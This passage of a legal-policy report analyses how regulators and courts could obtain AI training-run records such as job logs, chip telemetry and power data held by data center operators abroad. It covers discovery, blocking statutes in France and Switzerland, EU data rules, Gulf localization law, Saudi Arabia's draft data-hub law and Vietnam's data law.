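A court can also draw an adverse inference, which means deciding a disputed fact against a party that has not produced the evidence. The American restatement that Howell cited advises courts not to punish a company for contempt if it made a genuine effort to get foreign permission, but allows adverse findings even then. If California sued a developer for failing to report a large training run, a judge could infer from the missing logs that the run passed 10^26 operations.

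That inference is fair if the developer controls the logs. It is much less fair if an independent cloud provider refuses to release them, because the developer would lose its case over another company's decision. If telemetry has been deleted, the federal rules let a judge presume that the lost records were unfavorable only if a party destroyed them intending to keep them from the other side. An operator that routinely overwrote its chip readings each month would escape the presumption, unless it kept doing so after learning of the dispute in order to get rid of the readings.

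### Legal assistance treaties and the CLOUD Act

Governments that want to avoid such confrontations can use a mutual legal assistance treaty, under which one state asks another to collect evidence for a criminal case. A central office in the host state usually checks the request and passes it to police, prosecutors or courts. They collect the records under the host state's law, so the company does not have to break that law. But the host state can refuse or delay. The agreement between the United States and China does not stop American courts from ordering production directly, as China Justice Observer notes in its account of the bank case.

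The CLOUD Act, which Congress passed in 2018, offers a faster way to obtain electronic data. It requires communications and cloud companies under American jurisdiction to produce customer data they control in response to valid legal process, wherever they store it. It also lets the United States make agreements with other governments that remove legal barriers to disclosure, so that investigators in one country can send orders directly to a provider in the other. Britain and Australia have such agreements. China would be very unlikely to get one, because the act requires a partner to have strong protections for privacy and civil liberties.

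Neither channel suits a compute audit, because both are limited to criminal matters. The US agreement with China covers "proceedings related to criminal matters", and orders under CLOUD Act agreements must concern serious crime. A developer that fails to report a run faces a civil penalty under SB 53 and an administrative fine under the EU's AI Act. An auditor may also want to check a run before anyone suspects an offence. Investigators could use these channels if they later suspected a developer of fraud for lying about its compute, but by then the operator might have overwritten the telemetry.

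The CLOUD Act is also limited to customers' communications and the records a provider keeps about its customers. Job logs that a developer stores in its cloud account would probably qualify, but a building's electricity data might not. The Hague Evidence Convention is not a substitute because it applies to civil and commercial cases, and a regulator's audit is usually neither.

### Jurisdiction over the operator and danger to its staff

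A court order works only against someone the court has jurisdiction over. Two of the Chinese banks had consented to American jurisdiction when they opened branches in the United States, and the third had sufficient ties through its accounts at American banks. Syntronic's Beijing subsidiary disputed jurisdiction, and Cadence wanted to inspect its computers partly to find out whether employees had accepted licence terms that included consent to jurisdiction. It would be much harder to establish jurisdiction over a data center operator with no American office, customers or bank accounts, even if all its chips came from Nvidia.

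The court must also direct its order to someone who controls the records. Control usually includes a legal right to obtain a document, so it can depend on a developer's contract with its cloud provider. If the contract entitles an American developer to job logs and telemetry from a rented cluster in Malaysia, a judge can order the developer to get them. Without that right, the developer may have to produce only the bills and training logs it already has.

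An American judge cannot protect people in the host state from being punished there for carrying out the order. China's Ministry of Justice warned in the bank case that individual bank officers could face civil or criminal penalties. Howell thought criminal penalties unlikely, but an officer in China would have borne the consequences if she was wrong. An engineer in Guizhou who copies job logs for a court in California would bear the same risk. If the host state allows it, the developer could reduce that risk by sending copies to its office abroad during the training run, so that nobody in the host state has to act after the order arrives.

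## European laws that restrict disclosure to foreign authorities

Regulation 2271/96, known as the EU Blocking Statute, forbids companies and residents in the EU to comply with certain foreign laws and with court orders based on them. It covers only the laws in its annex, as EUbusiness explains, and those are American sanctions laws, mainly on Cuba and Iran. The annex includes no laws about AI, such as California's SB 53, so the regulation does not currently stop a foreign authority from auditing an AI training run in Europe. An operator in Europe that wants to withhold training records has to rely instead on France's Law 68-678 of 1968, Article 32 of the EU's Data Act, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) or, in Switzerland, two articles of the Criminal Code.

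### Adding a law to the EU annex

The Commission can add a foreign law to the annex through a delegated act, a measure it adopts under powers EU legislators have given it. Social Europe's *Europe Already Has a Weapon to Shield the ICC From Trump* points out that neither the Council nor the Parliament has to vote in favor, although either can object. The Commission used this procedure in 2018 to list the sanctions the United States was reimposing on Iran. To list SB 53, it would have to conclude that the law applies outside the United States and harms European interests. If it listed the law, a company in the EU would need the Commission's permission to give its logs to California's attorney general.

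The addition under discussion in 2026 concerns American sanctions on the International Criminal Court in The Hague, not audits. The EU took no countermeasures in 2025 when the United States sanctioned two of the court's judges who are EU citizens, according to Delo's *Bruselj pri ameriških sankcijah najraje tišči glavo v pesek*. In October 2026 the United States announced sanctions on the court itself. The Commission said on 14 October that it had made no decision (UNN's *The EU is in no hurry to protect the International Criminal Court* (2026)), and on 19 October a spokesperson said the statute "remains on the table" (Anews' *EU weighs activating blocking statute to protect ICC from US sanctions* (2026)). Since the Commission has hesitated to use the statute for a court on EU soil, it seems unlikely to use it soon for a data center's job logs.

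Companies might also ignore a listing. Delo reports that European firms follow American sanctions that do not bind them. A Social Europe article predicts that the statute will work better for the court, because the court's caterers and electricity suppliers have less to lose in the United States than banks trading with Iran had. A cloud provider with American customers and American chips has more to lose than those suppliers, so its position is closer to that of the banks.

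### What France's Law 68-678 covers

Article 1 bis of the French law forbids anyone to seek, request or disclose economic, commercial, industrial, financial or technical information for foreign proceedings, except through channels of international cooperation such as treaties. Article 1 forbids French nationals and residents, and people who represent or work for French entities, to give a foreign public authority information that could harm France's sovereignty, security or fundamental economic interests, except through the same channels.

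Nearly every training record is technical, industrial or commercial information, so whether Article 1 bis applies depends mainly on why someone wants the record. A French operator that exports its cluster's utilization readings for a lawsuit in California is collecting evidence, but an engineer in San Francisco who watches the same readings on a dashboard is not. A routine report to a regulator is harder to classify, because the regulator may have no proceeding open and may never start one.

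Article 1 applies even without a proceeding, but only if disclosure could harm a fundamental French interest. A single utilization percentage would rarely do so. Floor plans for a building that also serves the defense ministry could well do so, as could detailed logs from a cluster that French developers depend on.

Rouhette, Barda and Aramouni, lawyers at Signature Litigation in Paris, consider the name "blocking statute" misleading because, in their view, the law only directs foreign parties to treaties that their own countries have ratified, such as the Hague Evidence Convention. That fairly describes its effect on an ordinary lawsuit, but a routine compute audit usually falls outside those treaties. Cécile Di Meglio, head of litigation at the bank Société Générale, said at a 2023 discussion summarized in Skadden's *French Blocking Statute* (2024) that French companies still face conflicting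 laws in areas without a treaty.

### Penalties and the one known conviction

An individual who breaks the law risks up to six months in prison and a fine of €18,000, according to Alerion's *Strengthening of the French Blocking Statute*. The maximum fine for a company is €90,000. Alerion counts only one case in which French courts enforced the prohibition, with a fine of €10,000.

France's highest court decided that case in December 2007. A French lawyer had questioned a former director of the insurer MAAF to get information for American litigation over Executive Life, a failed Californian insurer. The lawyer had requested information rather than disclosed it. The closest equivalent in a compute audit would be a consultant in Paris who calls a data center engineer on behalf of a foreign regulator, so an auditor's own staff may be at as much risk as the operator's.

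French officials deny that the law goes unenforced. Joffrey Célestin-Urbain, then head of the economy ministry's Strategic Information and Economic Security Service (SISSE), said at the Skadden event that his office reports every violation it finds to prosecutors and that some cases may not be public. Rouhette and colleagues add that French criminal investigations are secret. Secrecy could explain the lack of public information about recent cases, but not why the law produced only one known conviction in its first four decades.

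A bill submitted to the National Assembly on 3 March 2026 would raise the maximum fine for companies to €5 million or 10% of turnover. Individuals would face up to five years in prison and a €1 million fine, according to Theatrum Belli's *Proposition de loi de sécurisation de l'économie française*. For a cloud company with a turnover of €1 billion, 10% would be €100 million, more than a thousand times the present maximum. A foreign judge would find it hard to dismiss a fine of that size as a minor hardship, but would still consider whether prosecutors enforce the law.

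### One office and a one-month opinion

France reformed the procedure in 2022 without changing the prohibitions or the penalties. Under Decree 2022-207 of 18 February, described in Jones Day's *France Adopts New Decree Reinforcing the Effectiveness of French Blocking Statute* (2022), companies must report foreign requests to SISSE. They have had to do so "without delay" since 1 April 2022, according to Debevoise's *French Blocking Statute* (2022). SISSE then has one month to give an opinion on whether Article 1 or 1 bis applies, which the company can show to the foreign authority. Article 36 of China's Data Security Law, by comparison, names no office and sets no deadline. France has no penalty so far for failing to notify SISSE, but the 2026 bill would introduce one.

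Célestin-Urbain said in November 2023 that referrals to SISSE had risen fivefold since the reform, though Skadden's summary gives no total number of cases. Civil proceedings accounted for 42% of them, criminal for 30% and administrative for 28%. North America was the source of 52%, and the EU and the UK together accounted for 30%. Opinions took 17 days on average, with those under Article 1 taking nearly a month and those under Article 1 bis taking five days. These averages imply that about half of the opinions concerned Article 1, so the office was handling more than routine document requests in private lawsuits.

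A month's delay is acceptable for most AI audits if the operator keeps its telemetry in the meantime. An opinion may also help the auditor, because SISSE can conclude that neither article applies to a particular file.

### Foreign courts disagree about the French law

Célestin-Urbain also claimed that companies that received an opinion, and the foreign parties who saw it, had complied with the law in 95% of cases. The figure comes from the office that administers the law and excludes companies that never asked for an opinion. Still, it suggests that many requesters accept another route when a government office explains one. Di Meglio said the opinions often help her bank persuade foreign authorities to use mutual assistance.

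Courts have differed on whether to give effect to the French law. Under *Aérospatiale*, American judges may order production despite the law, but they may also choose to use the Hague Convention. The California Superior Court chose the Convention in March 2024 in *Pitt v. Jolie*, a private dispute between the two actors, after SISSE gave an opinion. Scotland's Court of Session also authorized disclosure through the Convention in March 2025. But the High Court in London declined to apply the law in a June 2024 ruling, because it saw no real risk that France would prosecute the defendants.

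Rouhette and colleagues object that the English court considered only the defendants' risk, although Article 1 bis also forbids the other side from requesting the information. They regularly defend French companies in such cases, but their reading fits the 2007 conviction. The objection would carry less weight against a foreign regulator, whose officials can stay outside France and are unlikely to face a French court.

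### OVHcloud and the Canadian police

The closest known case to a demand for training logs involves OVHcloud, a French cloud provider. On 19 April 2024 an Ontario court ordered its French parent and its Canadian subsidiary to give the Royal Canadian Mounted Police customer information linked to four IP addresses, whose servers were in France, Britain and Australia. Nobody suspected OVHcloud itself of a crime. The police wanted subscriber information and metadata but not the content of communications, according to *What digital sovereignty?* (2025), a post on a Canadian privacy lawyer's blog.

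SISSE warned in letters of May 2024 and January 2025 that direct disclosure would be illegal. heise online's *Canadian Court* reports that France's justice ministry offered to speed up a request under the legal assistance treaty and that OVHcloud preserved the data. The police did not take up the offer.

Judge Heather Perkins-McVey ruled against both companies on 25 September 2025. She found that the French parent had a "virtual presence" in Canada because the group has data centers there and presents itself as one global business. OVHcloud maintained that the subsidiary had no technical access to the parent's records, but she found that the subsidiary had possession or control of the data, partly because it had once helped the police with an address in Germany. She accepted that French law applied but saw no real risk of prosecution, treated the treaty as optional and gave more weight to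 Canada's national security.

The blog post disputes most of this reasoning. The idea of virtual presence comes from a 2018 case about Craigslist, which had already promised to obey a Canadian order, whereas OVHcloud refused from the start. The post also argues, correctly, that a law still applies when it is rarely enforced, but enforcement affects how much hardship a company would suffer. A better objection is that two official letters and an offer of fast assistance showed a specific French interest, whether or not prosecutors would ever bring a case.

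OVHcloud sought review in a higher Ontario court. On 31 July 2026, 27 months after the order was issued, the company announced that Canada had charged both entities with failing to comply and with obstructing justice (OVHcloud, 2026). French authorities had said that a treaty request would take a matter of weeks. *Le Canada menace d'attaquer en justice le Français OVHcloud* (Boero, 2026) describes the prosecution as a threat, but according to OVHcloud's statement, Canada had already filed the charges.

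An AI regulator could use the same reasoning to reach a French provider with a foreign branch, though it would usually have no national security interest to cite. But France would also have less to offer the regulator, because the criminal treaty that let it promise the Canadian police quick help does not cover a routine audit.

### Article 32 of the EU Data Act

The Data Act, which has applied since 12 September 2025, adds duties for cloud providers. Under Article 32, they must take technical, organizational and legal measures to prevent foreign governments from obtaining non-personal data held in the EU if disclosure would conflict with EU law or a member state's law. Non-personal data includes most chip telemetry, power readings and job logs without usernames. If sending logs to California would break Law 68-678, a cloud provider in France therefore also has an EU duty to prevent the disclosure.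 The rule does not cover a developer that runs its own cluster and sells no cloud service.

Authorities in the EU can recognize or enforce a foreign order for these data only if it rests on an international agreement, such as a legal assistance treaty. Where no agreement exists and compliance would risk a conflict with European law, the provider may still disclose the data if the foreign legal system meets three conditions. An American court order would probably do better than a regulator's letter:

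| Condition | Order from a US court | Routine letter from a regulator |
|---|---|---|
| The foreign system requires reasons, proportionality and a specific demand, for example one linked to a suspected infringement | Likely if the order names one cluster and period | Doubtful if nobody suspects a breach |
| A court can review the provider's objection | Yes | Depends on the regulator's statute |
| That court can consider interests protected by European law | Yes, through the comity analysis | Only if the dispute reaches a court |

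The provider can ask a national authority whether a request meets the conditions, and must do so if it thinks the request affects national security or defense. If it gets no answer within a month, it may refuse the request. If the request qualifies, the provider must disclose only the minimum, which in an audit might be a summary of each job without the raw readings. It must also tell its customer first, unless the request serves law enforcement and secrecy is necessary.

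The Commission proposed changes to the Data Act in November 2025 as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package to simplify EU digital laws. The proposal would move a similar rule from the Data Governance Act into Article 32, extending the article to public bodies and data intermediaries. The conditions for cloud providers would stay largely the same. An operator should check whether legislators have adopted the proposal before relying on the current wording.

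### GDPR Article 48 and personal data

Article 48 of the GDPR contains a similar rule on foreign orders, but only for personal data. An order that is not based on a treaty is unenforceable in the EU, although the company may still send the data if it has another valid ground under the GDPR. Hausfeld's *Document production under the lens* (2022) notes that the article covers transfers to foreign regulators as well as courts. In a training run, it affects little beyond badge records and the usernames in job logs.

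A legal ground for transferring personal data is easier to find for Britain than for the United States. The European Commission has recognized British data protection as adequate, so an operator can transfer data there without further safeguards, though it still needs a lawful basis for disclosing the data. The EU's current arrangement with the United States covers only companies that certify under it (Chander 2026, *The National Security Internet*), so it does not cover transfers to a state attorney general.

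The maximum fine for an unlawful transfer is €20 million or 4% of global turnover, whichever is higher. That is far more than France can impose under Law 68-678, but an operator can usually avoid an unlawful transfer by replacing names with codes.

### Switzerland's Articles 271 and 273

Switzerland is outside the EU, so the Data Act does not cover records held there. Article 271 of its Criminal Code makes it an offence to perform an official act for a foreign state on Swiss territory without permission. Collecting evidence is normally a task for Swiss authorities, so a foreign inspector who copies job logs in a Zurich data center could commit this offence. So could a private auditor working for the inspector, or a local engineer who helps. The offence carries up to three years in prison or a monetary penalty, and at least one year in prison in serious cases.

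Swiss courts do apply the article. In 2021 the Federal Supreme Court upheld the conviction of an asset manager who had handed client files to the US Justice Department. Courts in London and Ontario gave the French law less weight because of the lack of prosecutions under it, but that would be a poor argument against the Swiss law.

Swiss officials generally accept that Article 271 allows a party to a foreign civil lawsuit to submit its own documents if refusing would only weaken its case. They are much stricter when the foreign order threatens a criminal penalty. The article also applies to acts in Switzerland, so it should not normally cover a log that the developer's American office already holds.

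Article 273 prohibits disclosing manufacturing and trade secrets to foreign authorities, organizations or companies, with similar penalties. It can apply to disclosures made abroad if the secret is sufficiently connected to Switzerland. An owner can generally release its own secrets unless a Swiss national interest is at stake, but it needs consent to release anyone else's. A developer could thus disclose its training settings, but would need the Swiss provider's consent to disclose details of the network design and a customer's consent to disclose traces of that customer's jobs.

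The Swiss federal government can authorize acts that Article 271 of the Swiss Criminal Code would otherwise forbid. In 2013 it offered permits to banks that wanted to cooperate with an American tax investigation. An AI regulator could ask for a similar permit, but the government may be less willing to help than it was in 2013, when it badly wanted the tax dispute to end.

### Clouds that must be immune from foreign law

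Some European buyers try to avoid these conflicts by choosing a provider that foreign governments cannot easily command. France's cybersecurity agency issues a standard, SecNumCloud, that requires providers to be immune from non-EU law. A provider must have its seat in the EU, and non-EU shareholders may hold no more than 24% of its capital or votes individually and 39% together. France requires this mainly of providers that serve government agencies and operators of vital services.

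Chander calls an immunity rule "data localization squared", because the data must be on local servers that a local company controls. He distinguishes it from the defenses that companies raise in court. A blocking statute becomes relevant after a foreign authority makes a demand, whereas an immunity rule limits beforehand who may provide the service. Google and Microsoft can still take part by licensing their technology to French companies. An American court could then order Microsoft to search its own systems, but the French company would hold the logs. LeMagIT's *Données hébergées en Europe* argues that storage in the EU alone gives little protection if an American company controls the data.

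An ownership cap does not stop a foreign country from claiming jurisdiction over a provider that does business there. Canada claimed jurisdiction over OVHcloud on that basis, even though OVHcloud offers services that meet the SecNumCloud standard. Chander notes that a strict immunity doctrine could also exclude local companies with foreign operations. Few large cloud providers would qualify under such a doctrine.

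Early drafts of the EU's own cloud certification had a similar requirement, reserving the highest level for providers with their global headquarters in a member state, but a later draft dropped it. Private developers can train outside a SecNumCloud service, so SecNumCloud will matter mostly for training runs that use government data or share a protected cluster.

### American and British requests for logs in France or Switzerland

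The table below assumes that a cloud provider runs the cluster and that an American or British authority wants the records as evidence.

| Record | In France | In Switzerland | Route that may remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip counts | Article 1 bis; Data Act | Article 273 if the number is secret | The vendor's sales records abroad |
| Job logs and telemetry | Article 1 bis; Data Act | Article 271 for collecting them; Article 273 for secrets | The developer's existing copy abroad |
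| Power data | Article 1 bis; Article 1 for sensitive grid details | Articles 271 and 273 | A monthly total, after a SISSE opinion or with Swiss permission |
| Facility plans | Article 1 if security is affected | Article 271 for an inspection; Article 273 for the design | A rack count without the plan, on the same terms |
| Access logs | GDPR and Article 1 bis | Swiss privacy law and Article 271 | Coded identities, on the same terms |

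Suppose California sues a developer for failing to report a training run on the French cluster. The developer can start with the training logs at its American office. If those lack the chip telemetry, the French provider should take the request to SISSE. The Hague Convention may then be available because there is a lawsuit, although France could object that a penalty sought by a state is not a civil matter. If the Convention request does not yield the telemetry, the American judge can weigh SISSE's opinion in the comity analysis and still order production.

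If California suspects fraud, prosecutors can use the criminal treaty. This channel is in regular use. An American Justice Department official in Paris said at the Skadden event that he was overseeing 350 mutual assistance cases, though he complained that filtering documents under the French law can slow urgent investigations. The American judge in the North Korea case called a request to China futile, but a judge would find it much harder to say that of a request to France.

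Neither treaty covers requests made before there is a lawsuit or a suspicion of wrongdoing. The authority must then rely on what the developer can lawfully supply, with an opinion from SISSE or a permit from the Swiss government where necessary. Britain's AI Security Institute brings no proceedings, so Article 1 bis may not apply to logs that a developer gives it voluntarily. Article 1 still applies if the logs are sensitive. A Swiss operator would be wise to ask the Swiss government before letting the institute's staff collect anything on site.

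Sending telemetry to the developer's foreign office during the run would again avoid much of this. In France, that is an ordinary business transfer if the developer uses the telemetry to manage its training. The contract should state this purpose only if it is true, because a copy made solely for a foreign regulator's case could fall under Article 1 bis.

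## Gulf localization rules and Saudi Arabia's draft data-embassy law

In Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE), whether a record may leave the country depends mainly on whose data it contains. Neither country is known to have a general ban, like those in Article 36 of China's Data Security Law and France's Law 68-678, on giving company records to foreign authorities. Both require sensitive government data and some data from regulated industries to stay in the country, but a private developer can usually send its training records abroad. Saudi Arabia has also drafted a law that would place some data centers on its territory, known as data embassies, under foreign law. This could make training records easier or much harder for an auditor to get, depending on which state's law applies.

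### Saudi and Emirati rules by type of data

Four Saudi bodies make most of the relevant rules, according to CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia*. The National Data Management Office (NDMO) sets policies for data held by public entities, and the National Cybersecurity Authority (NCA) issues security controls. The Communications, Space and Technology Commission (CST) regulates cloud services and data centers. The Saudi Data and AI Authority (SDAIA) enforces the Personal Data Protection Law.

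UAE federal law covers most of the country, but two financial free zones, the Dubai International Financial Centre (DIFC) and Abu Dhabi Global Market (ADGM), have their own civil and commercial law.

| Data | Saudi Arabia | UAE |
|---|---|---|
| Government data | NDMO's classification policy, with four classes from public to top secret; sensitive classes normally stay in the country | Security rules of the federal Cyber Security Council and of each emirate; sensitive data normally stay in the country |
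| Critical or regulated sectors | NCA's Essential Cybersecurity Controls; central bank rules for finance | Federal Law No. 2 of 2019 keeps health data in the country, with exceptions; central bank rules do the same for banks' main customer records |
| Cloud data | CST's cloud rules, which depend on how the content is classified | No general rule for private customers, whose own sector rules apply |
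| Personal data | Personal Data Protection Law (SDAIA); exports allowed on conditions | Federal Decree-Law No. 45 of 2021 (UAE Data Office), DIFC Law No. 5 of 2020 and ADGM's 2021 regulations (each zone's own commissioner); exports allowed on conditions |

The first version of CST's cloud rules, issued in 2018, sorted content into four levels. Providers could not move sensitive government content, or content that a sector regulator had restricted, out of the country unless Saudi law expressly allowed it. A foreign developer's job logs would have fallen into one of the two lower levels, which had no such restriction. Later versions rely on NDMO's classes.

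The NCA's controls apply to government bodies and to private companies that own, operate or host critical national infrastructure, which could include a large data center. The 2018 edition required these organizations to store their information in Saudi Arabia. A 2024 revision reportedly dropped that requirement and left the question to the data regulators.

Saudi Arabia's current transfer rules contain no general localization requirement outside certain sectors, according to National Law Review's *Saudi Arabia Proposes Significant Data Protection Changes* (2026). On 6 October 2026, the Saudi Data and AI Authority (SDAIA) proposed a general requirement. Companies would have to store personal data in the Kingdom but could still transfer it abroad under the existing conditions, according to Akin's *Saudi Data And AI Authority Proposes Amendments To Implementing Regulations* (2026). The consultation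 closed on 5 November, and the change would take effect 60 days after publication, which means January 2027 at the earliest.

Gowling WLG's *Saudi Arabia's Proposed PDPL Implementing Regulation Amendments* (2026) raises the question of what "storing" data in the Kingdom means for an AI service that spreads its data over several systems. The question matters less for an audit, which needs little personal data. An operator could send the auditor a copy of the data, though the operator would have to register with SDAIA as a company that transfers personal data abroad.

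### Training records that the rules leave alone

If a private developer trains on a private cluster and handles no government or regulated data, none of the localization rules in the table cover its chip counts, job logs or telemetry. Personal data law covers its access logs, and security rules could cover its facility plans and power data if the authorities treat the data center as critical infrastructure.

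Registering a company in DIFC or ADGM changes which data protection law it follows, but federal criminal law still applies in both zones. The federal penal code makes it a crime to reveal secrets learned through work unless their owner consents. A data center engineer in Abu Dhabi would therefore need the developer's consent before giving its job logs to a foreign auditor, wherever the engineer's employer is registered. That consent is much easier to arrange in a contract than to get from a developer already in a dispute.

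State ownership and state customers make the position less clear. Humain, one of the two Gulf companies with American chip approvals, belongs to Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund. NDMO's policies apply to public entities, but it is uncertain whether a state-owned company's operating logs count as government data. In the UAE, the cloud company Core42 agreed with the Cyber Security Council in September 2026 to develop a platform for Secret and Top-Secret government work, according to The Datatech Times' *Core42 and UAE Cyber Security Council sign sovereign AI cloud MoU* (2026). If private training jobs shared hardware with that work, the telemetry could reveal when a ministry was using the machines, and the operator would have good reason to withhold it.

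In most other cases, Gulf law allows an operator to answer a foreign regulator but does not require it to. An operator with no business in the regulator's country can therefore ignore the regulator's request. A data embassy might create an obligation to answer.

### Estonia's server room in Luxembourg

Estonia has the best-known working data embassy. It keeps copies of government data and systems in Luxembourg so that public services can continue if an attack destroys the servers at home. Monaco opened a similar facility in Luxembourg in July 2021, according to the Luxembourg government's *E-embassies in Luxembourg*. In 2026, the research firm Gartner still counted only a few countries with formal data embassies, according to Davison (2026), *Boom in data embassies predicted as nations combat ‘digital bullseye’ risk*.

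Estonia did not want to rely on the Vienna Convention, the 1961 treaty that protects embassies, because nobody knew whether a court would apply it to servers. Laura Kask, quoted in Microsoft's *Diplomatic immunity for data*, explained that Estonia did not want to be the first to find out. Estonia and Luxembourg signed a separate agreement on 20 June 2017. Its text is in the Chambre des Députés' *Projet de loi* (2017), the bill for Luxembourg's parliament to approve it.

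Estonia's agreement with Luxembourg bars Luxembourg's officials from entering the premises without Estonia's approval, except in a fire or similar emergency. They may not search or seize the data, which the agreement treats as Estonian state archives. Estonia's equipment is immune from legal process, and its communications receive the same treatment as an embassy's. Either country can end the agreement with 24 months' notice, after which Luxembourg may hand the archives only to Estonia's representative.

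Estonia's agreement with Luxembourg does not apply Estonian law inside the server room, although Siim Sikkut, then Estonia's chief information officer, told Euronews (2019) that "it's our territory, our jurisdiction". The agreement falls under international and EU law, supplemented by Luxembourg's. It protects Estonia's data from Luxembourg by requiring Luxembourg's officials to stay out of the room and leave the servers alone. Luxembourg's government told parliament that the center is not legally an embassy and that the agreement gives no immunity to individuals, so a technician who works there does not have the protection that the data have.

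A commercial training cluster would fit badly into this agreement, because the protection covers data that the Estonian state stores on equipment it owns, and a developer is a private company that often rents its chips. Estonia also has the originals at home, so an Estonian auditor seldom needs the copies, whereas a training run's telemetry may exist only in the host state. The Luxembourg site is also just a room in a government data center, while the 35,000-chip cluster would draw about 74 megawatts from the host's grid. A host that supplies that much power will want some say over its use.

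The Estonian precedent is also evidence for only one of the two possible uses of a data embassy, since it shows a host state agreeing to keep its own officials away from foreign data. Estonia never needed a host's help to get records from a private operator, so the precedent is not evidence that a host will give a foreign regulator such help.

### Three kinds of hub in the Saudi draft

Saudi Arabia's draft Global AI Hub Law would extend the idea to companies. CST (2025) opened a consultation on it from 14 April to 14 May 2025. Despite its name, the draft does not regulate AI models. It concerns "hubs", meaning data centers or physically separate parts of them, and provides for three types:

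| | Private hub | Extended hub | Virtual hub |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs it | A foreign government | An approved operator | An approved provider incorporated in Saudi Arabia |
| Who uses it | That government alone | The operator or its subscribers | The provider's customers |
| Governing law | The foreign government's | The partner government's, for hosted data and services | That of the state where the customer is domiciled or incorporated, for customer content |
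| What it requires | A bilateral agreement | A bilateral agreement and a separate one between the operator and the Saudi regulator | Saudi approval of the hub and of the foreign state |

A private hub resembles Estonia's server room but could offer broader legal protection. Pinsent Masons' *Saudi Arabia offers data sovereignty to foreign countries with ‘AI hub’ law* quotes a provision on immunities for staff as well as premises and data. A commercial developer could not use a private hub, because it is for the foreign government's sole use.

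Lawyers disagree about how much protection an extended hub would have. Al Tamimi's *Saudi Arabia Unveils Draft AI Law* (2025) says the draft applies the private-hub provisions unless the parties agree otherwise. CMS's *Shaping the future of data sovereignty* (2025) calls the wording unclear. EnterpriseAM's *Sovereign AI data centers to land in the Kingdom* says the operator would manage the hub under Saudi law, while the partner country's law would govern the data. A bilateral agreement would have to settle the question.

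The virtual hub is the most practical type for a developer that rents chips. It does not necessarily require a bilateral agreement, according to Clyde & Co's *Saudi Arabia releases a draft Global AI Hub Law redefining digital jurisdiction* (2025). O'Connell (2025) writes in *KSA* that the foreign state's courts and authorities could issue binding orders to produce, disclose or preserve customer content. Saudi authorities would help enforce the foreign courts' orders once they were "final and executable". According to EnterpriseAM, they would do so only within Saudi law.

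The draft law would let Saudi officials enter any hub in an emergency, and the Council of Ministers could end any arrangement to protect national security or if diplomatic relations broke down. In a virtual hub, Saudi authorities could also act if they reasonably considered that hosting the content might be a harmful act against the Kingdom "or any other state". After termination, the law would continue to apply to a virtual hub for at least 120 days so that customers could move their data.

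As of early December 2026, Saudi Arabia is not publicly known to have enacted the draft law, and no country is known to have signed an agreement under it. Semafor's *G42 pitches digital embassy plan to foreign governments* (2026) described the law as not yet enacted in January, and CMS's later overview of Saudi AI law still calls it a draft. DGA Group's *Saudi Arabia’s New Digital Economy* (2026) does not include it among the new AI and data policies it listed in July. Semafor reports that G42 is offering foreign governments "digital embassies" in the UAE, but only the UAE itself, not a company, can grant immunity from Emirati law.

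### A hub under the developer's home law

Suppose a California developer does the month-long 16-bit run from the earlier example on 35,000 chips rented from a Saudi provider. The developer reports 20% utilization, which keeps the run below California's threshold. The attorney general suspects that utilization was 50%, which would put the run above the threshold, and sues. The provider has no American office, so a California court has little power over it.

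If the cluster were a virtual hub with the United States as the designated state, the court could order the provider to preserve and produce the job logs. Once the order was final, Saudi authorities would be expected to help enforce it. Even without the hub, the court could order the developer to produce its own copy, so the hub would help most where the developer had deleted that copy or never had one.

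However, the order would cover only "customer content", which Pinsent Masons describes as software, data and other material that customers or their users store, transmit or process through the hub. Training logs that the developer wrote to its rented storage clearly qualify, and their token counts could indicate which utilization figure is right. The provider's own chip telemetry may not qualify, because the customer never stored it. Power bills, floor plans and door records almost certainly do not. The auditor could therefore get the developer's figures without independent records to check them against. A rental contract could reduce this problem by requiring the provider to copy its telemetry during the run into the developer's storage, where it would probably count as customer content.

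Timing is another weakness. Disputes such as Cadence's and OVHcloud's can last more than a year, so if the Council of Ministers ended the arrangement during such a case, the guaranteed 120 days would run out long before the order was final. The attorney general should therefore ask for a preservation order at once and have a copy placed outside the hub.

Nils Rauer, a lawyer at Pinsent Masons, suggests that hubs could let the EU's AI Act apply to data in Saudi Arabia. For a German developer, the designated state would be Germany, but the European Commission's AI Office is an EU body. Saudi Arabia's approval would therefore need to name the Commission, or a German authority might have to request the data.

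### A hub under a third state's law

The same rules could also protect the records from the developer's home state. The law of the customer's state governs a virtual hub, and the customer need not be the parent company. If the Californian developer rented the cluster through a new French subsidiary, French courts and authorities would have exclusive jurisdiction over the content. Saudi regulators normally could not interfere with it, and they would have no duty to enforce an order from California. Article 1 bis of France's Law 68-678 would forbid the subsidiary from disclosing the logs for the Californian case except through a treaty.

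The French law would delay an American court more than stop it. The court could order the parent company to produce any logs it controlled and treat the law as one factor in the comity analysis. The parent could put the logs out of reach only by giving up access to them, which is difficult if its engineers in San Francisco are running the training. France also offers a working channel for obtaining evidence through its economy ministry and the Hague Evidence Convention. Article 32 of the EU Data Act would not add another barrier, because it protects only data held in the EU.

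A developer that wanted stronger protection would choose a state with a broader ban and no working treaty channel. China's Article 36 would not cover logs in Riyadh, but Decree 835 could if a Chinese subsidiary held them. An extended hub might protect even more, because if the third state's agreement included the private-hub immunities, Saudi officials would need that state's consent to enter the building and count the chips.

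Saudi Arabia would have reasons to refuse such an arrangement. In Computer Weekly's *Data embassies and US embargo halt give Saudi AI hope*, analysts said the draft law was partly meant to help the Kingdom obtain restricted American chips. Washington would be unlikely to keep approving chips for a building that nobody could inspect. The clause on harm to "any other state" would also give Saudi authorities a legal ground to act if another government persuaded them that a hidden run was dangerous. But the draft leaves that judgment to the Saudi authorities, so it gives the other government no right to the logs.

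A foreign regulator would do best to object before training starts. O'Connell notes that the Saudi authority would approve each virtual hub together with its designated states, and would keep a register of both. The regulator could ask Saudi Arabia to approve only states that respond to compute audits. The regulator could also require developers to declare which company is renting the cluster and which state's law will govern the logs.

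## Vietnam, Indonesia and Malaysia: three degrees of restriction

Of the three countries, only Vietnam has a general law that could hold up a foreign request for a private company's training records. Indonesia requires government systems to stay in the country but lets private operators store data where they like, and Malaysia has no general localization rule. An auditor could still fail to obtain any records from Malaysia, because no general rule obliges a data center to keep its telemetry or show it to a foreign authority.

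### Vietnam's rule on foreign requests

The National Assembly of Vietnam's *Law on Data* (2024) took effect on 1 July 2025. Under Article 7, "competent agencies of Vietnam" decide on requests from foreign law-enforcement or justice agencies for the data of Vietnamese organizations and individuals. The rule resembles Article 36 of China's Data Security Law, but it depends on whose data the foreign agency wants rather than where the data are stored.

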